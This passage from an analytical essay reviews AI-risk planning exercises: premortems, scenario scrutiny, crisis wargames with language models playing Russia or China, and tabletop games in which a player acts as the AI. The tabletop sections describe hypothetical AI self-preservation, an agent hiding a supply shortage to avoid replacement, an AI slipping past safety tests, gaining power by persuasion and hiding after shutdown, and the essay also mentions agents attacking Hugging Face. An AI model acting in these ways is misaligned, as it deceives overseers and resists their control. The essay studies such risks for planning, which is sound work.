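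Replacing two planners in a premortem with people who know how AI models fail helps slightly more than doubling the size of the group. Adding people who think alike doesn't help, because they all miss the same ideas.

Real staffs fall somewhere between the first two rows. Writing separately stops participants from copying each other, but officers who went to the same schools and read the same briefings will still tend to write the same things. A facilitator can do more about this when choosing participants than during the exercise.

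Inviting people who know how models fail makes a premortem more useful to the planners. It also makes the exercise less informative about the planners themselves, because an AI safety researcher can be expected to raise misalignment whether or not the planners would have thought of it.

Even after an idea is on the whiteboard, the group may drop it in the fourth step. If nine people blame late chips and one blames the supply agents, late chips will win a simple vote. The group would do better to ask which failure would do the most damage and which one the plan does not address.

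The group can then work backwards. The agents stayed in use because the ships had no other way to order parts after the department closed the old ordering system in 2027 to save money. The current plan includes that closure, and the staff can delay it until the fleet has shown in a drill that it can manage without the agents.

### Testing AI policy against a detailed story

Two recent proposals for thinking about AI resemble premortems. One is *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published in October 2025 by Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that had earlier published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast. Turner and Kokotajlo challenge anyone with an AI policy to write a plausible story in which that policy makes the world better. The writer should keep asking what happens next, and whether each government and company in the story is still acting in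 its own best interests.

One target is the goal of beating China to AGI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with a year's lead. It could hack Chinese AI programmes, bomb them, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy rapid economic growth until China caught up. A president whose goal is to "win the race" still wouldn't know which to choose, and a scenario writer has to pick one and describe China's response.

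The method changed the AI Futures Project's plans. Its writers wanted the United States and China in their story to agree to pause development before AI systems became superhuman programmers. They realised that neither side could reliably check the other's compliance, since much of the necessary technology didn't exist. So they went back to an earlier point in the story and added an emergency programme to develop it.

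Another example tests laws that would make AI companies liable for harm. A fictional American company has a model that speeds up its research fiftyfold, but the company can't tell whether the model is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the model, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. A liability law does little to resolve that choice. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that such a law could help with other problems. They also accept that its supporters may find the scenario implausible, in which case the two sides at least know what they disagree about.

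In scenario scrutiny, a writer starts from today and tries to reach a good outcome, while a premortem group starts from an imagined failure and looks for its causes. Scenario scrutiny also needs only one writer, who may share all the assumptions of the policy under test.

Keysor and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution about this, since students who imagined success became no less confident than those who did an unrelated task. Turner and Kokotajlo also warn that writing a detailed story can create false confidence, and that people tend to overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine. They suggest using outside reviewers and asking "what if?" questions, such as what happens if alignment proves much harder than expected. A staff that adopted their questions would have to discuss misalignment, though the exercise's designers would have supplied that threat.

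They also advise testing a policy in several different futures, since even a writer's best guess may be unlikely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can try out policies in each future. Using several futures guards against attachment to a single story, but someone still has to choose which futures to include.

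The AI Futures Project followed its proposal with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy for delaying superintelligence. On a podcast for Lawfare, a law and national security publication, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. A story about what a good policy would achieve doesn't show whether any government will choose it.

### Planning for the worst

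Chorev and Predd (2025), both of RAND, make the other proposal in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue from the experience of recent presidents. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an administration's foreign policy. Policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly hadn't planned for the most difficult forms those forces might take.

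Chorev and Predd think AI could be even more disruptive. Nobody knows how it will develop, so they want leaders to prepare for severe events, whether those leaders expect much from the technology or little. They write that some measures that seem unnecessary or infeasible today will look obvious in hindsight.

In a premortem, participants imagine that a particular plan has failed and have to supply the causes. In contingency planning on pessimistic assumptions, someone first decides which bad events to prepare for, so a danger they leave out may never come up. Designers also write the crisis in RAND's Day After AGI exercises, but those exercises end with backcasting, which means working back from an imagined future to what should happen now.

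Planners also differ on what "the worst" is. A staff that most fears China reaching AGI first will prepare by moving faster, while one that most fears losing control of its own systems will want more testing and a reliable way to shut them down. Chorev and Predd want Washington both to reduce risks and to "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness", but a staff could follow their advice to assume the worst while pursuing only the second aim.

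### Why few defense premortems are public

It is unclear whether any defense body has published a premortem on AI. The known CIA memos and the published French scenarios are not premortems, because neither starts from the imagined failure of the planners' own AI plan.

Defense staffs use the method. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, report using it on American defense strategies, including the reviews the Pentagon conducts every four years. Miller, who learned the technique from a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, led an outside red team that examined new military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. Miller and Rosenblum say that in about two dozen reviews, both the red team and the officials who commissioned the work always learned something new from the premortem.

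Miller and Rosenblum also did a brief premortem on premortems and found three ways the exercise could backfire. Opponents inside the government could use its findings to attack the strategy, perhaps by telling the secretary of defense that it took only an hour to find a dozen major problems. The results could leak to the press or Congress. Participants could also weaken or delay the plan in a hopeless attempt to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, with people they trusted, and kept no written record.

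Their reasons are especially strong for AI. A leaked page of Pentagon planners explaining how they lost control of their own systems would help the programme's opponents in Washington as well as enemies abroad. The lack of a public example is therefore weak evidence either way, as with the classified French scenarios.

The secrecy also makes it harder to carry out Klein's last step, which is to reread the list every few months. If planners in 2025 had written down "our agents leave a test and attack a company", they could have recognised the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an early sign of the failure they had imagined. A staff that kept no list would have to rely on someone remembering the conversation.

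## Role-playing a rival state

Adversary role-play examines an opponent's decisions, while a premortem examines the planners' own. Experiments suggest that having people play the parts and interact with each other predicts an opponent's decisions much better than having an analyst work alone and ask, "What would I do if I were Beijing?"

### What players add to thinking

An analyst thinking through a crisis alone may imagine that Beijing blockades an island, Washington sends ships, and Beijing backs down. If two teams play the same crisis, the team playing China may refuse to back down because the American team has just embarrassed it in public. Neither team planned this, and the analyst would probably not have thought of it. A live opponent may do things that would never occur to the analyst. Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers* recalls the strategist Thomas Schelling's observation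 that nobody can list such things for himself.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Kesten Green (2002) tested whether role-play predicts what people in real conflicts decide. Green used six conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Some students read a description and chose the most likely decision from a list, which Green calls unaided judgment. Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, did the same using their training. Other students acted out the conflict in the roles of the people involved, and Green used their decision as the forecast.

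He later added three conflicts in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). In one, from 1975, Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, which reduced the flow of water into Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, and Saudi Arabia called them to talks. The players had to decide whether Iraq would go to war, Iraq would bomb the dam, or Syria would release more water, as it eventually did.

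Green and his colleague J. Scott Armstrong also tested "role thinking", in which a forecaster works alone and considers how each party sees the situation, as people are usually advised to do. In *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates tried it on nine conflicts.

| Method | Six conflicts | Eight conflicts | Nine conflicts |
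|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | | 28% | 28% |
| Unaided judgment, students | 28% | 31% | |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% | |
| Role thinking, students | | | 33% |
| Role thinking, naval postgraduates | | | 31% |
| Role-players who interact | 64% | 62% | 60% |

Imagining oneself in the opponent's position was therefore little better than guessing, even for naval officers in training, while students who acted out the roles were right about six times in ten. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2021), conflict experts who used unaided judgment did no better than chance. They did better when they worked systematically from similar past conflicts, but not as well as the student role-players.

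Single role-plays were still wrong nearly four times in ten. When Green took the most common result from all the role-plays of each conflict, he predicted seven of the eight correctly. Most defense staffs play a crisis only once because exercises are expensive, so they lose much of the method's accuracy.

### Objections to the experiments

The three sets of conflicts overlap, so the figures aren't independent. But in the three conflicts that were new in 2005, role-players were right 63 percent of the time, about the same as before.

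Most of the eight conflicts were about pay or business, such as a strike by American football players and a fight over a telephone company. Only one, the Euphrates dispute, was between states. Role-players predicted its outcome correctly in nine of ten attempts and game theorists in six of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants also chose from a list, and Green acknowledges that he compiled most of the lists after the conflicts had ended. The right answer was therefore always among the options, usually with only two or three others. A staff trying to predict what Beijing will do about AGI has no such list, and any list it writes may omit the right answer.

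Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, answered several objections from reviewers. Role-players kept their lead when he removed any one conflict from the analysis. Their advantage was about the same in conflicts that were hard to predict as in easy ones, which counts against the suspicion that Green had picked cases that suited role-play. But Armstrong had long promoted the method, and he told Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. Armstrong wanted someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

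It is also unclear why role-play helps. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises a commentary by Wright, who suggested that people have experience of quarrels and settlements but recognise its relevance only once they are in one. If so, role-play should work best when the real decision-makers resemble the players.

### Playing a rival known from one's own reports

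In Green's experiments, neutral and well-informed observers wrote the conflict descriptions, but a red cell playing China usually has to rely on what its own government has collected about China.

Suppose an American red cell plays the Chinese leadership in a race to AGI. Its file contains reports on chip purchases, stolen designs and speeches about technological leadership, because American agencies were looking for these. The players conclude that Beijing is racing. The team playing Washington sees this and speeds up, the red cell speeds up in return, and everyone leaves more certain that China is racing. The players would not find out if Chinese leaders were privately more worried about losing control of their own AI.

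Playing a role changes how people read a file. Green describes an experiment in which people read identical material about a legal dispute after being told which side they would represent. Each group's idea of a fair judgment shifted towards its own side. A red cell may therefore notice that an American report on chip controls would look like an attack to someone in Beijing. But it still has to invent whatever the file leaves out, and it will probably do so from its own habits of thought, which is the mirror-imaging it was set up to prevent.

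Armstrong recommends choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent (*Role Playing*, 2001). This is easy enough for a pay dispute but harder for a rival state, because an American colonel has little in common with a member of the Politburo. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, by an officer who has played the enemy in Pentagon wargames, describes the job as turning knowledge of an adversary into a fight in that adversary's style, so any mistake in that knowledge will also affect the fight.

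Decision-makers can also ignore a good result. Before New Zealand reorganised its electricity market in 1999, executives at one generating company role-played their competitors. The behaviour was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it, but a manager told Green that the role-play had "already foretold the future". According to Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool*, the US administration ignored a role-play by senior officers during the Vietnam War. That exercise had found that not bombing North Vietnam would work better than either limited or full-scale bombing. People tend to retell such stories when the role-play looks right afterwards, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often role-plays are right.

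### The CSIS crisis games of 2023

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two games to study how a rival's AI affects decisions in a crisis between nuclear powers. The rival had no players in either game.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in which twenty-nine people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played the fictional Green State, which had a treaty to defend Orange State against Purple State. The designers had written Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated each round whatever Green did, from a territorial standoff to limited missile strikes and then to a broad conventional attack.

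CSIS randomly assigned players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple used AI but not how far its leaders and forces relied on it. CSIS concluded that varying AI capabilities had no observable effect on strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy, intelligence, and economic and military pressure, and they gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But the groups differed in how much they knew about Purple's AI, so the games didn't test whether better AI makes a rival more dangerous.

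The only significant difference came in the third round, when players who didn't understand Purple's AI chose more aggressive conventional strikes. With only 29 players, the games could easily have missed other effects.

On this basis, CSIS recommended that the national security community "stop worrying about Skynet", the fictional AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The games don't support that advice, because Purple's AI existed only in the briefing and nothing in the script allowed it to act against Purple.

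Players did raise some problems with AI as an unreliable tool. They feared that Purple's warning systems might mistake extra reconnaissance for preparation for war. Some also worried that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old information and worsen their advice. These are fairly good examples of threats, but the AI in them still works toward Purple's goals.

### ChatGPT as Russia

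*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which 15 defense attachés and other officers from 12 NATO countries played against an ordinary version of ChatGPT acting as Russia. The institute wanted to test the model rather than the officers.

The crisis began when Russia, with a naval escort, anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. Over five turns, the officers tried to agree on a response and ChatGPT produced a single Russian decision, which might include several actions.

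The institute's instructions assigned a weight to each Russian institution and gave Putin's regime the most. The weights could shift slightly during play. For example, the defence ministry gained 0.1 if NATO used force. The instructions also penalised risky actions, based on the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

Averaging risks can hide a serious danger. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, a move with a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation and no other risk averages 0.3 across three risks, the same as a move that scores 0.3 on all three. The designers' choice of formula therefore affects which moves "Russia" considers reckless.

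ChatGPT kept up pressure without starting open war. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. These moves split the officers between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument.

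Four outside specialists on Russia then reviewed the model's behaviour. They and the officers recognised the ambiguity and deniability as Russian, but the specialists found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, never lashed out after a humiliation, and never had one leader privately pressure another. The Russia it played also had no corruption, broken equipment or officials who lied to their superiors. Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions, which rewarded caution and described Russia's institutions but not Putin's temperament. The instructions also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

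The specialists' criticism shows that outside review can catch a poor imitation, but it is less useful for catching mistakes that the reviewers share with the players. The institute relied on the specialists' judgment instead of that of actual Russians, so an accurate move might have been rated less realistic if it was unlike anything Western specialists expect.

### Red Kraken

CSIS also had AI play the enemy in an exercise on 21 July 2026. Members of two House of Representatives committees took part, with a bipartisan group playing Washington. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the designers trained the agent playing Beijing on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario is set in summer 2027, when Chinese forces have effectively quarantined Taiwan and Beijing wants to slow the American troops coming to help.

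Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets. Five were ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and information: stolen credentials, misinformation, manipulated sensors, logistics software, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads). A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

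The American team spread its defenses widely. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers to their customers. In the third move, it targeted AI-enabled logistics software that the Americans had left undefended and tried to corrupt the data used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

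CSIS interprets this as a Chinese strategy of buying time, but the game's rules may explain part of the behavior. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. An attacker who does the same wins nothing, but one who puts six on each of five targets wins all five. An attacker from any country would learn to concentrate its tokens, especially if it moved after seeing the defense.

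CSIS points out that Red Kraken's port attacks resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese-backed hacking group, but an agent trained on past Chinese operations should produce attacks like these. Its training material also included CSIS's own studies of cyber strategy. The material couldn't include operations that nobody detected, which may be the ones Beijing considers its best. Red Kraken lets Americans practice quickly and repeatedly against China as they already understand it, but its attacks are weak evidence of what China will do next.

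### Language models as stand-ins for people

Several experiments have tested how closely language models imitate human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both the teams and the models played advisers to the American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. In the second move, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia.

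Overall, the models' choices looked fairly similar to people's. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as people did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9. The models also reacted differently to orders. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese ships more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

In the simulated discussions, a single model wrote the lines for every member of a team. The members made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players were all strict pacifists or all aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did.

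That should worry anyone building an automated red cell. Wolfe recommends giving the model a detailed profile of the Russian leader, but a model that ignores the difference between a pacifist and a sociopath may also ignore the difference between Putin and a cautious civil servant. Lamparth and colleagues had the models play the American side. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better, but designers would still need to test this by changing the profile and checking whether the model's decisions change.

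In Green and Armstrong's results, role-play did well when separate people dealt with each other, but one person imagining all the parties did little better than chance. A model that writes both sides of an argument may be closer to the second case. Red Kraken and the attaché exercise avoided some of this problem because the model faced real people.

Newer work suggests that the instructions can matter as much as the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe wargames between two AI-run nuclear powers. They expected escalation because the researcher Kenneth Payne had found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his simulations. Instead, the two states found ways to de-escalate, even when one had extra nuclear weapons. The states used nuclear weapons only when that side also had an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

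League and Dawson don't claim to know the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their games, unlike Payne's, let the models invent moves instead of choosing from a menu. But their result makes another of Wolfe's recommendations look risky. She wants future AI opponents to have a clearly defined strategic objective, because ChatGPT's Russia sometimes seemed to act without one. An objective might make the model more purposeful but also much more willing to use nuclear weapons, and the players could mistake that willingness for an insight into Russian thinking.

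Green got better forecasts by combining many role-plays, but different groups of people had played them. League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running the game repeatedly measures those biases more precisely but doesn't correct them. They also found that in a set of Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier. A red cell that repeats history is of little use for a crisis over AGI, which has no precedent.

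### When the only opponent is a state

Most events in a role-play are players' moves. If the only opposing seat belongs to a state, any AI on that side appears as one of the state's assets or actions. It can write China's malware, guide Purple's missiles or warn Russia of an attack, but it can't refuse Beijing's orders, because no player decides its goals. A player might guess that an AI is acting on its own, but the umpire would have to change the game for that to be true.

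In exercises with AI opponents, it is easy to miss that the AI is playing a state rather than itself. An AI agent chose the moves in *Red Kraken*, but always on Beijing's behalf. Organisers can also write a failure into the story without adding a seat for the AI, as Lamparth and colleagues did with a misfire that made the American weapon an unreliable tool. They could also have written in an AI that escapes, as RAND's designers did in Robot Insurgency, or given the AI itself a seat, as some other exercises do.

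An exercise built to study China isn't at fault for focusing on China, because state threats are real. American officials believe that Volt Typhoon got into communications, energy, transport and water systems to prepare for disruption in a crisis. Members of Congress have good reason to find out how a few days' delay at a port could hold up an army. If the game had also included a rogue AI, they would have learned less about ports.

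This reply is right about each exercise taken alone, but it doesn't justify drawing conclusions about dangers the exercise left out, as CSIS did about Skynet in 2023. It also doesn't excuse an organisation that runs only such exercises and so never tests whether it can control its own AI.

The organisers of *Red Kraken* supplied nearly all of the threat. They chose the ten targets, including the five that involve AI and information, and the agent chose among them. The threat depended entirely on China, and CSIS reports no player who suggested that an American AI system might go wrong by itself. The general threat was also familiar. The National Security Commission had warned in 2021 about attacks that corrupt an AI system's data, and CSIS itself cites Microsoft's 2025 report that another Chinese group, Silk Typhoon, had tried to break into IT supply companies. The exercise adds some detail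 about how an attacker might move from closing ports to corrupting cargo schedules.

CSIS opens its account with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents only the day before the exercise, so the designers could hardly have built the game around it. The recommendations came later, and several would help against a misaligned agent as well as a Chinese one. They include strict limits on what agents may do, tested ways to return to an earlier model, and procedures for working by hand. But CSIS presents them as protection against hostile states, and a department that adopts them for that reason may not think to apply them to an agent that no enemy has tampered with.

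In the attaché exercise, the organisers chose the platform crisis and ChatGPT filled in many of the details. The officers recognised the methods as Russian, so the threat wasn't new to them, but the exercise did show where allies might disagree. This scenario, too, depended entirely on Russia, since AI did not feature in the story.

In one instructive error, the model declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform and cited a 1974 treaty on safety at sea. The Latvian attaché objected that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. Wolfe lists the citation among the model's factual errors, but also praises the model for inventing a legal framework that forced the allies into a difficult debate. Russia might well make a false legal claim on purpose, but the officers had no good way to tell whether ChatGPT was simulating such a tactic or had made a mistake. Wolfe suggests making the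 model record the alternatives it considered and why it rejected them, which might help, though League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their own reasoning.

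## Role-playing the AI system

In some exercises, one player acts as the AI system and pursues goals unknown to the others, who play governments, companies and the public. The AI can therefore cause trouble that no state ordered.

Suppose a player in the role of a navy's AI supply agent reports that the fleet is ready to sail. The report depends on what that player wants. A player who wants the fleet supplied has no reason to lie, but one who mostly wants the agent to stay in service may hide a shortage that would get it replaced. The player in charge of the American side gets the same report either way and has to decide whether checking it is worth the delay.

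The person playing the AI can also bargain. She might offer the Americans faster weapons research in exchange for more computing power, and they might accept because they fear that Beijing's AI has offered Beijing a similar deal. Washington and Beijing would then share the problem of AI systems that bargain for their own ends, which can't arise in a game where every AI obeys its owner.

Writing a rogue AI into the story doesn't have the same effect as having someone play it. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), players respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, but nobody plays the agents.

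### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project used tabletop exercises of this kind to prepare its forecast, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues report that the forecast drew on more than a dozen of them, with hundreds of participants. Other groups have since run the exercise.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes one such session. Play begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee. It codes as well as the company's best engineers and matches human experts at a growing range of other tasks. Players take the roles of the US government, China, the press and public, the AI company's leadership, its safety team, and the AIs. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when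 the outcome is uncertain.

Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours allows six to eight turns, or six months to two years of events. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, so an exercise that starts this late tends to make agreement look difficult.

The AI's capability grows from turn to turn. The person playing it draws its goals at random from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. The other players therefore can't assume that the AI is against them just because someone is playing it.

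### Playing a misaligned AI

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, played the AI in a 2025 session with about a dozen people. He sat opposite the people playing the US president and the president's chief of staff, and beside a man who represented everyone working on AI safety. The session followed the timetable of *AI 2027*, in which AI systems help build their successors and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Adler's character became more capable each round, including at training more powerful AI.

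Adler rolled dice to determine the values of the AI he played. He writes that it wasn't evil, but that it was supposed to put preserving itself ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

Adler's goal probably makes for a better exercise than a wish to destroy humanity. The AI has no reason to oppose people who let it keep running, and might be helpful for most of the game. The conflict starts when someone proposes to replace it. Companies regularly replace old models, so the player acting as president could set off the crisis with a decision that seemed routine.

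### Two sessions with opposite endings

Another participant has described two sessions of the same exercise. In each, one government was more competent, and much more worried about AI, than the participant expects a real government to be. In the first, it was the American government, which led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, it was the Chinese government, which considered both an AI takeover and American dominance through AI unacceptable, and the AIs won easily.

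The participant mostly attributes the difference to bargaining power. In the first session, if talks failed, the United States could go back to winning the race and accept some risk of a takeover. China's alternative was worse, so it had reason to take almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose Washington. In the second session, China had less computing power and less influence abroad. It had nothing to offer the American government and the leading company, which weren't worried about losing control.

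The AI in the second session was very interested in gaining power but observed certain ethical limits. American companies' safety tests missed its interest in power because they mainly covered flagrant misconduct, which the AI wouldn't have committed. The AI gained much of its influence through persuasion. Everyone important needed AI advisers, and any conflict between people gave the AI an opportunity. The participant isn't sure that real systems will be so persuasive.

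At one point, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, then became more important because a month of its production now made up a larger share of the total. A planner considering bombing data centres to slow the race might overlook that this could make Taiwan more worth fighting over.

These are one person's impressions of one session of each kind. The second session began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one organiser thought China's players could have been more aggressive, so an earlier start or a bolder team might have changed the result. The participant couldn't name the other players because the session had a confidentiality rule.

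There seems to be no public tally of how the AI Futures Project's sessions ended. A tally would be useful because, in Green's experiments, single role-plays predicted much less reliably than many taken together. Without one, nobody outside the project can tell whether an American-led pause usually works in this exercise or worked only once.

### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and companies, and nobody plays the AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

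The basic version has four teams, two for states and two for technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator then works out the results from scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

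Research leads through four levels to "radically transformative AI", which might change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams can also research safety, but that slows their progress toward the top level. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe.

Several teams often reach the top level in the final turn, and each rolls separately. If any system is unsafe, the scenario ends badly for the world. The following probabilities are illustrative and assume independent rolls.

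| Chance that each system is safe | One team deploys | Two teams deploy | Three teams deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 13% |

Under these rules, a company that does careful safety work can still lose because its rival didn't. Two teams at 70 per cent are worse off together than one team alone at 50 per cent. This gives players a strong reason to cooperate, even if they care only about their own side.

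Misalignment enters the game late, however, and as an accident. An unsafe system is not a character until someone deploys it, so it can't mislead its owner in the second turn or offer China a deal in the third. Players learn a good deal about how competition might lead people to release a dangerous AI, but much less about how to deal with one.

### What the facilitators saw

When companies published their research, a race between them almost always followed. Companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but near the end they either ignored it until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

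In quite a few games, the state that was behind and its companies attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and in a few games someone used nuclear weapons. These games made the facilitators much more worried about war. A state may feel justified in attacking if it expects to lose its independence to a rival's AI, even one it thinks will work perfectly, so solving the safety problem doesn't remove this danger.

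Agreements to slow AI development or to develop AI jointly were rare, and teams often broke them. In some games the facilitator secretly asked each party to a treaty whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with a large research programme chose to defect, and defecting was easier if the parties had put little work into verification.

The games that went better usually involved coordination between states. Teams that paused before reaching the most advanced AI often avoided catastrophe, although the facilitators thought such caution might be less realistic. Stopping earlier in the game also seems to have been easier than holding back a finished system. In almost every game at least one team championed safety, which helped but didn't guarantee a good ending.

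Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. This is an unusual conclusion for people who describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, but it is poor evidence about China because most players came from Europe and North America and were less comfortable in Chinese roles. They may have engaged in a more charitable form of mirror-imaging than usual, in which they imagined what a sensible government would do and assumed Beijing would do the same.

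### How much the rules decided

Several of these patterns follow partly from the rules. The designers set up Intelligence Rising so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually seemed slow. The facilitators also found nationalising companies easier in China than in the United States, but they had required American teams to pass extra checks, such as a test of opposition in Congress. Those checks may well be realistic, but they prevent the games from serving as independent evidence that nationalisation is easier in China.

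The players' refusal to delay deployment is more informative, since they had a free choice. But the game rewarded teams for meeting their victory conditions, and teams often reached the top level on the last turn. A player who waits at that point gives up a chance of winning and never sees the benefit of waiting. Real leaders might also face deadlines, such as an election or a rival about to catch up, but they would expect the world to continue afterwards.

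Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper, so they could have pushed the stories in particular directions. They compared notes over the years, so their impressions aren't independent. They filled in the game's record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The game concentrates on big companies, although much of the innovation came from small ones. The researchers hope that other teams will build similar games and compare results.

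The game's designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would consider the possibility. They report that the faster pace turned out to be surprisingly accurate. That is a good reply to anyone who dismissed the timetable as far-fetched in 2020, though it doesn't show that the safety dice were also right.

### Can a person play a superhuman AI?

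Adler writes that his plans were probably all worse than those of an actual superintelligence. This is a fundamental problem with having a person play the AI, because a person can't reliably think of a plan that only a more capable mind would find.

If a human playing the AI wins with moves that everyone finds believable, a more capable AI could presumably win too. A loss is harder to interpret, because the player may have missed something that a more capable AI would have noticed. This doubt applies less to the easy human victory in the pause session, because the pause was meant to keep the AI from becoming that capable.

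The facilitator can make up for a player's limits by ruling that a superhuman AI would have found a way, but then the outcome depends on what the facilitator believes. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes an extreme case from a similar game. The humans agreed internationally to shut down the AI and unplugged all the servers, but the shutdown took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. After discussion, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone in the end, perhaps by some means they would never think of.

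They may have been right, but a sceptic could have watched the same game and concluded that a hunted program on a few computers would fail. The game couldn't settle the disagreement, so a headquarters shouldn't treat it as evidence that shutting down an escaped AI is hopeless. The few months' delay is a more useful result, because officials can find out how long a real shutdown would take.

The AI Futures format partly answers the objection by starting with an AI at roughly human level. A person can play that AI reasonably well, but less well as the AI becomes more capable. A player of another game has suggested letting an online audience play the AI together, so that the AI could do more each turn than one person can manage. A crowd would probably find more plans than one player, but still only plans that people can think of.

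Another complaint is that the real world might contain millions of competing AIs, because copies of one model can have different instructions and so pursue different goals. An organiser of the second session replied that the game did include many factions. The five largest controlled about 90 per cent of the computing power, money and access to powerful people, so a few AIs mattered far more than the rest. This is a fair simplification if computing power stays concentrated, but a game that spread it more widely might end differently.

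The organisers also set the odds of misalignment, so the sessions can't show how likely it is in reality. If half the goals in the set are misaligned, about half the sessions will begin with a misaligned AI, whatever the players do. An organiser who thought misalignment unlikely might include one such goal in twenty, and would have a good chance of running ten sessions without seeing it.

Adler defends including misaligned goals by arguing that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, though the first powerful ones might turn out well by luck. That justifies including both aligned and misaligned goals in the set, but it doesn't establish how likely either is. The exercise is better suited to exploring what people would do if an AI were misaligned and they didn't know it. Staff who reject the exercise's odds can still learn from how the player acting as president responds,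 and the organisers have encouraged players to write their own versions.

Facilitators must also decide within minutes whether an agent can break into a bank or whether a government can find the agent. Players of similar games have complained that umpires' hurried rulings limit creative strategies. Running the same scenario under different facilitators would show how much the rulings matter. If the AI always wins under one facilitator and always loses under another, the result depends mostly on who is facilitating.

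### Whether these are defense exercises

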